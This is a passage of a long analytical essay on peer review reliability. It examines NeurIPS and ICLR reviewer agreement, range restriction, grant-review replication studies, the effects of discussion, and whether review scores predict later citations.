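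| Reviewers per paper | Reliability if r = 0.50 | Reliability if r = 0.26 | Flip rate if r = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 47% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 32% |
| 26 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 23% |

Even with 26 reviewers per paper, nearly a quarter of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran again, because many papers lie close to the cut-off. NeurIPS had 21,575 submissions in 2025, so it would have needed about 561,000 reviews to give each paper 26. If a review takes three hours and a working year has 2,000 hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, that would be about 840 years of work for a single conference.

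Smaller increases in the number of reviews per paper don't help much either. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that raising ICLR's 2027 average from 3.1 reviews per paper to the previous year's 3.9 would take about 50 working years of reviewing. In their simulation, this would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

Reliability also limits how well scores can predict anything else. The correlation between an average score and the shared quality behind it is the square root of *R*. This is 0.51 for one review with a reliability of 0.26, and 0.76 for an average of four such reviews. An outside measure can correlate more strongly with the score only by luck or by also picking up the reviewers' individual quirks. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) make this point about funding decisions in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, where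 they argue that low agreement among experts caps how closely any other method of evaluation could match them.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that all errors are independent. Adding reviewers does not remove errors that reviewers share.

### Journals, grants and a narrow range of quality

Journal reviewers are inconsistent too. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled results from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a journal review was 0.34, and the average kappa between reviewers was 0.17. That kappa is lower than the roughly 0.33 at NeurIPS, but it compares single reviewers, whereas the NeurIPS figure compares whole committees that each combine several opinions.

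Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel also found that studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower agreement. Results from small studies vary more, and if researchers are more willing to publish the ones that show high agreement, the pooled average will be too high. The true figure for journals may therefore be below 0.34 and closer to the estimates for NeurIPS.

Grant review looks similar. Sandström and Thelwall summarise research on American and European funding programmes, where correlations between reviewers are often between 0.2 and 0.4.

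Reliability compares differences between papers with differences between reviewers, so it can be low even when reviewers are careful. It falls if the papers become more alike, even if the reviewers judge as before. In the 2014 model, the standard deviation of shared quality was 1.13 points. If the same reviewers received only papers from a narrower band, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the variance of shared quality would fall from 1.28 to 0.16. The variance from differences between reviewers would stay at 1.27, so reliability would drop from 0.50 to 0.16 / (0.16 + 1.27), or 0.11. If all the papers were equally good, reliability would be zero.

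An experiment found no agreement among reviewers of proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, but it used only strong proposals. In *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) later examined real scores across the full range of applications and found that reviewers agreed reasonably well. When they kept only the best proposals, the estimated reliability often fell to zero, an effect called range restriction. They concluded that a zero from such a selection is not evidence that review is arbitrary.

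The NeurIPS estimates do not have this flaw, because the chairs drew the duplicated papers at random from the whole pool. But range restriction probably helps explain why the 2021 committees agreed so little about orals and spotlights. Once a committee has set aside the weaker papers, the differences between the remaining papers are small compared with the differences between reviewers.

The same effect can create a false trend. Huang simulated nine years of reviews with a constant reliability of 0.45 and removed a growing share of the lowest-scored papers each year, as happens when discouraged authors withdraw. The estimated reliability for the remaining papers fell by about 0.03 a year. When Huang kept the low-scoring papers in, the decline disappeared.

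### What ICLR's public scores show

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers, so researchers can estimate reviewer noise without a second committee. Arbuzov and colleagues used the first-round scores from 2023 to 2027. Their model has only two parts, a paper's quality and a separate error for each review. The public data don't identify reviewers, so a reviewer's harshness counts as part of the error. They fit the model to each paper's pattern of scores, allowing for changes in the rating scale between years.

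The review noise *v* is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper is 1 / (1 + *v*), which is also the reliability of a single review. Noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so reliability fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Over the same period, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458.

Huang studied 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 with a similar model, but used final scores because the review dataset contained no others. The table compares the two estimates. Its last column gives the chance that a paper from the top tenth is rejected in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulated conference.

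| Year | Reviewed papers | Reliability, first scores (Arbuzov and colleagues) | Reliability, final scores (Huang) | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | – | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | – | 25% |

The scores through 2025 suggest that the first-score column fell because of range restriction, meaning that the submitted papers differed less from one another in score, rather than because of a flood of hurried or inexperienced reviewers. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among reviews of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. If only the variance among reviews had changed, reviewers would have agreed more in 2025 than in 2023.

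The narrowing happened at the top of the scale. Scores of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% of all scores to 7.8%, and the share of papers averaging 6 or more fell from 21% to 13%. The share of very low scores hardly changed. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the new submissions were mostly middling or whether reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8. The effect on an author near the cut-off is the same either way, because reviewers disagree as much as before but the differences between papers' scores are smaller.

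Most of the jump to 25% in the last column came from the smaller number of reviews and the coarser rating scale in 2027, rather than from noisier reviewing. When Arbuzov and colleagues gave their simulated 2026 conference the noise level of 2027 and changed nothing else, rejections of top-tenth papers rose by only about one percentage point. Even if every reviewer judged quality perfectly, only 77.5% of the papers accepted under the 2027 scale would belong in the top 32%, because the conference would have to choose at random among papers with identical scores.

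Huang then simulated decisions using a statistical rule, fitted to 28,476 past outcomes, that turned a paper's scores into an acceptance or a rejection. Each paper went to two simulated committees, which disagreed on 20% to 25% of the papers, depending on the year. Huang found no robust trend in disagreement over time. With two reviewers on every committee, it rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two thirds of that rise disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers. With the number of reviewers that ICLR actually used, the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

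Huang tested the method against a real experiment, which is unusual for this kind of work. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, excluding withdrawn ones. Huang's simulation gave 24.0% with three reviewers per committee, which is within the margin of error, but 21.9% with four, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. NeurIPS usually had four, so the method probably overstates how consistent committees are.

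Huang suggests two possible reasons for the gap. First, the simulated committees apply a fixed rule to the scores, whereas real area chairs add some unpredictability. Adding random variation to the decisions raised the four-reviewer figure to 25.7%, which would be enough to close the gap. Second, reviewers' scores may converge in discussion, which would lead the model to overestimate how much the scores reflect the paper.

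The test is also better at ruling out overly consistent reviewers than overly noisy ones. Huang estimated a reliability of 0.38 for ICLR 2021. When Huang replaced it with 0.7, simulated disagreement fell to 11.5%, far below the real figure. With 0.2, it was 25.6%, which fits the experiment. Huang also found that, with four reviewers, any reliability between 0.13 and 0.28 would fit the NeurIPS result. The Spearman-Brown estimate of 0.26 is inside that range.

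### First scores, final scores and "quality"

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two ICLR studies, over both the level of reliability and its trend, comes from when they measured it. Arbuzov and colleagues had three snapshots of the 2023 scores. Noise was 2.73 (a reliability of 0.27) in the week that ICLR released the reviews, 2.22 (0.31) two weeks later and 1.31 (0.43) at the end. Huang's estimate from that year's final scores is also 0.43.

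The two analyses also agree on the trend when only final scores are compared. Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in the noise of these scores from 2018 to 2025, and neither did Huang. The decline appears only in first-round scores.

First scores are probably a better guide than final scores to what a second committee would do. Final scores at ICLR agree much more closely than first scores, but at NeurIPS 2021 the correlation between separate committees barely changed during discussion. Some of the agreement in final scores is therefore probably specific to the group that reached it, like the 14% in the 2014 scores.

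Timing does not explain the whole difference between the two studies. In 2023 the flip rate was 32% in Huang's simulation with four reviewers and 44% in the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues. Part of that gap comes from the stricter cut-off that Arbuzov and colleagues use. They accept 32% of a pool that includes most of the withdrawn papers, while Huang leaves out withdrawn papers and accepts about 40% of the rest.

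All of these models define quality by agreement among reviewers. Lawrence calls the first term of the calibration model "objective quality", but it is only the part of a score that reviewers of the same paper share. Arbuzov and colleagues state that a shared judgment may be wrong. In their simulation, a paper is in the top tenth if it would rank there when scored by a very large number of ICLR reviewers. If those reviewers all favour a fashionable method, papers that use it belong near the top by definition. The simulation would then count rejecting an unfashionable paper as correct, even if the whole field came to rely on that paper ten years later.

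## Why reviewers disagree

Statistical models of review scores treat every difference between two reviewers of the same paper as noise, whatever the reason. Reviewers may differ for at least four reasons. The paper may be borderline, so that both reviewers find the decision close but decide differently. One reviewer may have noticed a faulty proof, or an earlier paper with the same result, that the other missed. The reviewers may agree about the paper's strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. Or they may disagree about whether the result was worth having.

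Reviewers can give the same paper a 4 and a 7 for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Closer reading would catch more faulty proofs, and an agreed formula would stop reviewers from weighing the criteria differently. For borderline papers, a conference needs to add reviewers or accept that its choice among them will be partly arbitrary. There may be no way, or no need, to resolve disputes about what a field should try to find out.

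### What the area chairs thought

After NeurIPS announced its 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues contacted the area chairs and senior area chairs who had handled the 203 papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. They let the chairs read the other committee's reviews and discussion, and asked for their views on the difference. They received answers about 99 of the papers, but from both committees on only 18.

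In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. One area chair described this as "noise on the decision frontier", where one committee happened to feel more generous or more excited about the work. In another 45% of the answers, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in the remaining 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

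Respondents who did see a real disagreement described two kinds. Sometimes the committees differed over how valuable the contribution was or how serious its limitations were, and a few of these cases divided experts. In other cases, one committee found a significant problem that the other missed, such as close prior work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method.

The 7% is a rough guide to how common missed problems were. A committee that overlooked an error should concede after reading about it in the other committee's reviews. If every such committee did so, and both sides of a split were equally likely to answer the survey, about 14% of the answers would concern missed problems, half from committees that had missed the problem and half from committees that had caught it. The true share could well be higher. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that people find it hard to change their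 opinions, and that the chairs who answered may have been the more diligent ones.

Errors serious enough to justify rejecting a paper were rarer, and account for only the four late rejections. In two other cases, both committees knew about a flaw but disagreed about whether it justified rejection. The conference eventually accepted both papers on conditions that the committees set together.

### Co-authors disagree too

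A hurried reviewer may misunderstand a paper, but its authors know what is in it. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021. Four days after the deadline, they asked everyone with more than one submission to rank those papers by scientific contribution, without discussing their answers with co-authors. Authors had ten days to reply, and about a third of the possible rankings came back.

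When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers without ties, they disagreed on the order 32% of the time. Authors disagreed with NeurIPS about as often. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher in 34% of cases. Authors rarely expected this, since in 93% of pairs they gave a higher chance of acceptance to the paper they thought was better.

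Many models of peer review, including the one NeurIPS used to calibrate scores in 2014, assume that each paper has a true quality. If it does, authors should be able to rank two of their own papers. Because co-authors often disagree on such rankings, Rastogi and colleagues conclude that perhaps nobody can rank papers objectively. Nihar Shah, one of the study's authors, wrote in a summary for Communications of the ACM that judging quality may be a task "with no objective right answer".

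Co-authors put 32% of pairs of papers in opposite orders. Two people ranking papers at random would do so for half of the pairs, so co-authors' judgments evidently have a good deal in common. If judgments follow a bell curve, the share of pairs that two people put in opposite orders is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between their judgments, and 32% corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. By the same formula, two individual NeurIPS reviewers, with a correlation of about 0.26, would put 42% of pairs in opposite orders, and two whole committees, with a correlation of 0.586, would do so for 30%. By this measure, two co-authors agree about as well as two committees do.

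The comparison is rough, and its main flaws bias it in opposite directions. Leaving out ties removes some of the closest pairs, which makes co-authors look more consistent. But two papers by the same people are probably more alike than two random submissions, so they are harder to rank.

People can also disagree about a question that has a right answer. Two engineers who know every detail of a bridge may disagree about how long it will stand, even though it will fall down in some particular year. Co-authors may likewise disagree about a paper's later influence, because they know what they wrote but not what other people will do with it. They may also favour the papers they put more work into. The survey is better evidence against a simpler theory, that reviewers disagree because they haven't read the paper properly, since co-authors disagree a lot about papers they know well. But it covered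 only overall contribution, so it cannot show how often co-authors would disagree about something narrower, such as whether a proof is valid.

The statistician Weijie Su proposed asking authors to rank their own papers and then adjusting the review scores to fit. Su's method assumes that the author's ranking is correct, but about a third of the time a co-author would have given the opposite ranking. The ranking could still be useful as one more well-informed opinion.

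### Reviewing the same grant proposals again

Researchers had run similar experiments on grant proposals long before NeurIPS did. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had recently judged, with 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Under the auspices of the National Academy of Sciences, new reviewers assessed them by post, as the foundation's own reviewers had. Both rounds used close to four reviewers per proposal.

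Cole, Cole and Simon ranked the 50 proposals in each field by average score, once for each set of reviewers. They counted a "reversal" when a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which happened to 25% of the proposals. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and the applicant and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". Two random rankings would have produced 50% reversals, so 25% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

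Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that the reversals were only a more dramatic way of presenting disagreement already visible in the scores. The correlations between the two sets of average scores were 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields. If scores follow a bell curve, correlations like these imply reversals for 27% to 30% of proposals. Harnad also doubted that the number of reversals showed how many funding decisions would change. The foundation's staff did not choose from an even mix of strong and weak proposals, and they considered reviewers' comments as well as scores. In economics they also had a panel's advice, which the experiment did not repeat.

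With four reviewers per proposal, the correlations imply a reliability of 0.27 to 0.33 for a single review, about the same as at NeurIPS some forty years later. Harnad's deeper complaint was that Cole, Cole and Simon wrote about disagreement as if it were randomness. Reviewers can also disagree for good reasons, and a correlation between their scores can't show whether they did. Harnad thought that disagreement of this kind might even make the final judgment more valid.

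Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, analysed written critiques as well as scores. They closely replicated the review process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 43 reviewers assessing 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their critiques. An application's score depended more on who reviewed it than on the research proposed.

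However, all 25 applications had won funding. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the "excellent" ones got it immediately and the "good" ones after revision. The narrow range of quality therefore probably explains much of the low agreement.

Another of their findings depends less on the range. Individual reviewers scored weaknesses consistently, but their scales differed. One of the researchers explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that the same number of weaknesses could lead to quite different scores from different people.

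Little of the disagreement between reviewers arises because some are stricter than others, which would be easy to correct. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and measured how far each score was from the average for the same application. The typical distance was 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Correcting every score for the reviewer's general strictness reduced the disagreement by only about 1.5%. A similar correction also made little difference at NeurIPS in 2014.

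More than half of the variation in these distances (55.2%) was specific to a particular reviewer reading a particular application. Another 24.1% came from some applications being more divisive than others. Only 3.1% came from some reviewers being habitually further from their colleagues than others, so a few eccentric reviewers were not the main source of disagreement. Most of the rest came from one small funder with twelve reviewers. If reviewers do have personal scales for weaknesses, the scales must depend on the kind of weakness, since a general tendency to be harsh explains so little.

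Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists' scores were about 15% further apart than those of general panel members, though they had expected the opposite. If reviewers disagreed mostly because they missed things, specialists should have agreed more. Specialists may notice more questions on which informed people differ, although the funders may also have sent them the most complicated applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found that reviewers with more expertise did not agree more. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding recommendation for 81% to 82% of weaker applications and 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, whether their expertise was high or low.

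Greater effort by reviewers seems to reduce disagreement a little. In the Norwegian data, reviewers who had more responsibility for an application, and were supposed to examine it in depth, disagreed about 6% less than other panel members.

### From several criteria to one score

Reviewers usually judge several qualities and then must combine them into one score. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, Lee (2015) compares this with a problem the philosopher Thomas Kuhn saw in how scientists choose between theories. Scientists may all value accuracy, scope and fruitfulness, but there is no single objective rule for how much each should count. The NIH tells reviewers to weigh its criteria as they see fit.

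Reviewers who agree on every criterion score can still rank two papers in opposite orders if they weight the criteria differently, as in the earlier example of papers A and B. To estimate how much disagreement this could cause across a conference, suppose two reviewers agree exactly on the soundness and significance of every paper, and that the two qualities are unrelated, vary by the same amount and follow bell curves. One reviewer gives soundness 70% of the weight, and the other gives it 30%. Their overall scores then have a correlation of 0.72, and they rank 24% of pairs of papers in opposite orders. If sound papers also tend to be significant, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two qualities, the reviewers disagree on 14% of pairs. By the same kind of calculation, individual NeurIPS reviewers disagree on roughly 42% of pairs. Weights as different as these could therefore explain part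 of the disagreement but not most of it, so reviewers must also differ about how sound or significant a paper is.

Sandström and Thelwall summarise research showing that grant reviewers weigh originality, feasibility, track record and likely impact differently even when they follow the same guidelines. But Lee is at least as worried about weights that reviewers share. In an analysis of 32,546 NIH applications from 2010, a one-point change in the score for methods moved the overall score nearly five times as much as a one-point change in the score for innovation. If a funder wants innovative research, reviewers who all care mostly about methods will agree with one another and choose the wrong proposals.

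Lee's suggested remedies include having institutions tell reviewers how to weigh the criteria, or having editors collect a separate score for each criterion and deliberately accept some papers that excel on one reviewers tend to neglect. Neither would fully solve the problem. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen, 2022) uses social choice theory, which studies how to combine several rankings into one, to argue that grant reviewers often cannot avoid some bias of this kind.

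A formula would also need reviewers to score each criterion independently. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* kept the descriptions of a proposal's significance, innovation and research environment the same while weakening its methods or its investigator. Reviewers tended to give the unchanged criteria lower scores too. When the same reviewers scored proposals again two weeks later, their new scores agreed only moderately with their earlier ones. Some of the disagreement between reviewers therefore comes from each reviewer's own inconsistency over time.

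### Disputes about value

Reviewers who agree on the facts and the weights can still disagree about what counts as significant. Lee cites a survey in which 72% of social science editors considered new effects more important for their field than successful replications. Lee thinks replications and null results (studies that find no effect) matter a great deal, because a literature without them exaggerates how strong and common effects are. Lee and one of these editors could agree that a replication was sound and that significance should count for half of the score, but Lee could rate its significance high and the editor could rate it low.

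This dispute is partly a matter of taste, and it can become one about facts only after people agree on the purpose of a journal. If the purpose is to build an accurate record, whether excluding replications serves it is an empirical question, and Lee has a strong case. If the purpose is to tell readers about new ideas, the editors may be right.

It is hard to measure how common such disputes are. In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed most about the humanities and least about mathematics and the natural sciences, as one would expect if disputes about value matter more where less can be proved. But the gap was only 0.07 points on the seven-point scale, and nearly all the evidence on differences between fields came from one funder.

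*Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes another apparent example. After scientists had scored proposals for a health research funder, patients and other people with a stake in the research joined the review. Only 13 of the final top 25 had been in the scientists' top 25. Patients may well value different things from scientists, but about half of the NeurIPS list of accepted papers also changes when the conference draws new reviewers of the same kind. Without a second group of scientists for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the patients' values.

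### Does discussion help?

Discussion hardly brought the two NeurIPS committees' average scores closer together in 2021, even though it might help reviewers agree on what matters. It ought to be most useful when one reviewer has missed something, because a colleague can point it out.

In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement within and between simulated NIH panels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Individual reviewers' scores had an alpha of 0.08. After discussion, alpha rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them. Discussion had led the members of each panel to agree with each other, but different panels had settled on different scores.

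Earlier studies summarised in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that panel discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues note that people in a group may defer to a senior colleague or stay close to the first opinion they hear, which narrows the spread of scores without adding information about the proposal. But low agreement is not inevitable, since reviewers in the European funding scheme that the Marie Curie paper examined already gave similar scores before they met.

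In ICLR's public records for 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues found that among papers that reached a decision, 69% of individual ratings never changed, 30% went up and 1.5% went down. Most of the change came from reviewers who had started well below the others. About three in ten papers had one rating at least two points lower than the rest. Half of these low reviewers raised their scores, and the conference accepted 53% of the papers whose low score rose, compared with 19% of those where it didn't.

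These rating changes roughly doubled the agreement between two reviews of the same paper. To isolate their effect, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference and replaced each simulated rating with the final rating of a real review that had started at the same score and at a similar distance from the other reviewers' scores. This reproduced reviewers' tendency to move towards their colleagues' ratings, without giving them new information about the paper. A paper "belongs" on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by the judgment that reviewers share.

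| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews, first scores | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| The same, after the simulated changes | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| The same, after the real changes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Selected papers that belong, first scores | 62.8% | 61.3% |
| The same, after the simulated changes | 59.6% | 57.7% |

Agreement rose in the replay, but selection got worse. Only about a third of the papers that the replay added to the list belonged there, compared with half of those it removed. A low score is some evidence that a paper has problems. If the reviewer raises it merely because the others liked the paper, that evidence is lost, and the paper may take the place of a better one.

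The replay leaves out what real replies from authors can do, such as showing a reviewer that the "missing" experiment is in the appendix or that an objection to a proof rests on a misreading. Arbuzov and colleagues accept this, but the public scores don't show how often it happens. Real agreement rose to 0.33, compared with about 0.27 in the simulation. Some of the difference may come from reviewers who learned something, and some may come from reviewers changing their scores to match a decision. Nearly all of the gain was on papers that ICLR later accepted, and the records don't show whether the scores changed before or after the area chair decided.

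The NeurIPS experiment partly tests this, because the same authors replied to both committees. When a reply corrected a mistake that only one committee had made, the two average scores should usually have moved closer together. Overall they hardly moved closer, which suggests such corrections were too rare or too small to affect the scores much. But if both committees had made the same mistake and the authors corrected both, the scores would have become more accurate without becoming more alike.

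Reviews can also change authors' opinions of their own work, which committee scores do not measure. In a second survey by Rastogi and colleagues, about half of the authors who answered had changed their opinion of their own paper after reading the reviews. Among those whose papers NeurIPS later rejected, more than 30% had a higher opinion of the paper than before. Only 12% of those eligible replied, and a changed opinion is not necessarily more accurate. To find out how often discussion corrects mistakes, someone would have to read the exchanges and check who was right.

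## Do review scores predict later influence?

To test whether reviewers can judge a paper's significance, researchers have to wait to see whether others use it. Most studies measure use by counting citations, the references later papers make to it.

### NeurIPS 2014, seven years on

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores of the 2014 submissions with the logarithm of their citation counts. They used the logarithm so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051. Chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.05 in either direction in a sample that size, so the result is indistinguishable from zero.

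The conference had rejected 1,264 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of them. The correlation between review scores and later influence for these papers was 0.22, too high to be chance. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers had been good at recognising weak papers but poor at recognising strong ones.

"Good" overstates how well the scores predict citations. If scores and log citations follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means that the higher-scored of two rejected papers gets more citations 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two accepted papers, the figure is 52%.

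The reviews did contain some information about the accepted papers' later citations, though. Reviewers' answers to the separate question about likely impact had a correlation of 0.16 with log citations, even though the two committees had agreed so little on that question. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Confidence may predict citations because popular topics have more reviewers who know them well and more researchers to cite them, or because clearly written papers are easier to review and use.

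### How selection hides a correlation

The conference's own selection produces some of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers. Suppose sixteen papers get scores from 1 to 16, and their later influence follows the same order except that each neighbouring pair is swapped. The paper that scored 15 is the most influential, followed by those that scored 16, 13, 14, and so on. The correlation between score and influence is 0.98. If the conference accepts the four papers with the highest scores, the correlation is 0.96 among the twelve rejected papers but only 0.60 among the four accepted ones, although the reviewers' mistakes are the same size in both groups.

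This is range restriction, the effect that Erosheva and colleagues found could hide agreement between grant reviewers. When scores and outcomes follow bell curves, the correlation within a selected group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where *r* is the correlation in the whole pool and *u* is the standard deviation of scores in the group divided by their standard deviation in the whole pool. If a conference accepts the top quarter by score, as NeurIPS roughly did in 2014, *u* is 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. A whole-pool correlation of 0.29 would then produce the 0.22 that Cortes and Lawrence measured among rejected papers.

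| Papers | Spread of scores (*u*) | Expected correlation | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.29 | – |
| Rejected | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Accepted | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Range restriction alone would lower the correlation among accepted papers to 0.15, which accounts for about two fifths of the drop from 0.22 to 0.05. The remaining difference is a little under twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but it may well have another cause.

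The area chairs' discretion is one possible explanation. If they accept a paper despite a low score, they have probably seen merits that the score doesn't reflect. Such papers further lower the correlation between score and later influence among acceptances, even when the area chairs are right about them.

Selection can also lower a correlation by more than the formula predicts. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a pilot screening test whose scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training. Among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, while the formula predicts 0.34. This low correlation doesn't mean the test was useless for choosing pilots.

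Range restriction may also help explain why impact and confidence predicted citations better than the main score did. The conference selected mostly on the main score, so it narrowed the range of that score most. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers in a large collection of conference reviews were no more confident when they gave high overall scores than low ones. Selecting on the main score would therefore leave the spread of confidence almost unchanged.

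The scores' unreliability also limits how strongly they can correlate with citations. For the 2014 committees, the maximum correlation was about 0.74, the square root of the 0.55 correlation between their scores. Range restriction lowers that maximum to 0.63 among rejected papers and about 0.48 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence found only 0.05 among accepted papers, far below what they would have found if later researchers had cited papers exactly as the reviewers' shared judgment implied, so unreliability by itself explains little of the result.

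The ceiling on the correlation between review scores and later influence is falling at ICLR. Based on the reliabilities that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate for first-round scores, it was about 0.77 in 2023, with four reviews per paper, and about 0.65 in 2027, with three. A follow-up of the 2027 papers will probably find a weaker correlation than one of the 2023 papers, even if reviewers' shared judgment is just as good.

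### What publication does to citations

Cortes and Lawrence pooled accepted and rejected papers to avoid range restriction. They got a correlation that looked strong, but they did not trust it because accepted papers had both higher scores and the advantage of appearing at NeurIPS. The pooled correlation would be positive even if reviewers could not predict influence and readers simply cited what the conference published.

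The journal itself seems to have some effect on how often an article is cited. Journals occasionally publish the same article twice, and *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) cites several studies in which the version in the higher-impact journal got more citations than the other. The text was the same, so the journal must have made the difference. Such duplicates are rare, and the paper proposes a more general method that uses preprints, versions that authors post online themselves. A journal's prestige cannot affect how often people cite a preprint before the journal publishes the article, so those early citations give a baseline.

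Exposure may affect citations even among papers at the same venue. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compared papers at leading computer science conferences, adjusting for venue, the authors' standing and time online. Papers posted as preprints before acceptance got 65% more citations in the following year than papers posted afterwards. Feldman and colleagues warn that early posting may not have caused the difference, since authors may be quicker to post their best work.

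Comparisons between conferences have a similar problem. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that more selective conferences had much higher median citations, but authors who expect little interest in a paper may send it somewhere less competitive. Separating the effects of selection and exposure would require an experiment that accepted some papers at random.

Exposure could explain part of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers at NeurIPS in 2014. The accepted papers all appeared at the same conference. The rejected ones went to various venues, and those with higher scores probably reached more visible venues sooner. Scores would then predict citations among rejected papers whether or not the reviewers had judged them well. Leaving out the 584 rejected papers that weren't traced could have the opposite effect. If most of them were weak and never cited,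 their omission made the correlation look lower than it was.

### Later conferences

Hoepner and colleagues have much larger samples of accepted papers. For NeurIPS in 2021, 2022 and 2023, the correlation between average score and the logarithm of citations per month was between 0.085 and 0.103. Each year had more than 2,200 papers, enough to rule out a correlation of zero. Correcting for range restriction in the same way as for the 2014 figure gives roughly 0.17 to 0.21 for all submissions. For ICLR between 2018 and 2023, the correlation among accepted papers ranged from 0.12 to 0.19.

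These figures also have problems, because Hoepner and colleagues left out uncited papers and included some that had been out for little more than a year. When they divided the 2023 ICLR papers by subfield, the correlation rose in some subfields and disappeared in others, so different citation rates across subfields may explain part of the overall correlation. Still, reviewers' scores for accepted papers appear to predict influence slightly, and the 2014 correlation of 0.051 is roughly consistent with that.

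The rejected papers are harder to reconcile with Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tracked citations over 16 months for papers submitted to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. It compared papers by the same author, separately for accepted and rejected papers. Among accepted papers, an author's highest-scored paper averaged 25.6 citations and the lowest-scored 17.6. Among rejected papers, the averages were 10.0 and 9.2. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the larger one was among accepted papers, the reverse of the 2014 pattern.

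A few papers have a large effect on these averages. One accepted paper in the lowest-scored group had 979 citations, which adds at least 3.5 to the group's average of 17.6. Su and colleagues used raw citation counts, which give such papers more weight than logarithms would. Also, 16 months is a short time to measure influence.

Authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. The accepted papers that authors ranked first averaged 27.4 citations, compared with 13.8 for those they ranked last. For rejected papers, the averages were 12.4 and 6.4. Authors may know which of their ideas will matter, but they can also win citations for the paper they like best by promoting it. Su and colleagues allowed for self-citations and for when preprints appeared, but some other kinds of promotion are harder to detect.

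Another recent result seems to support Cortes and Lawrence but is hard to rely on. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited, it reports a rank correlation of 0.49 between human ratings and citations. But the most-cited tenth of those papers had an average rating of 5.32, and the least-cited tenth 5.06. A correlation of 0.49 would normally produce a much larger difference. The 1,000 papers are also unrepresentative, because they were chosen by their citations.

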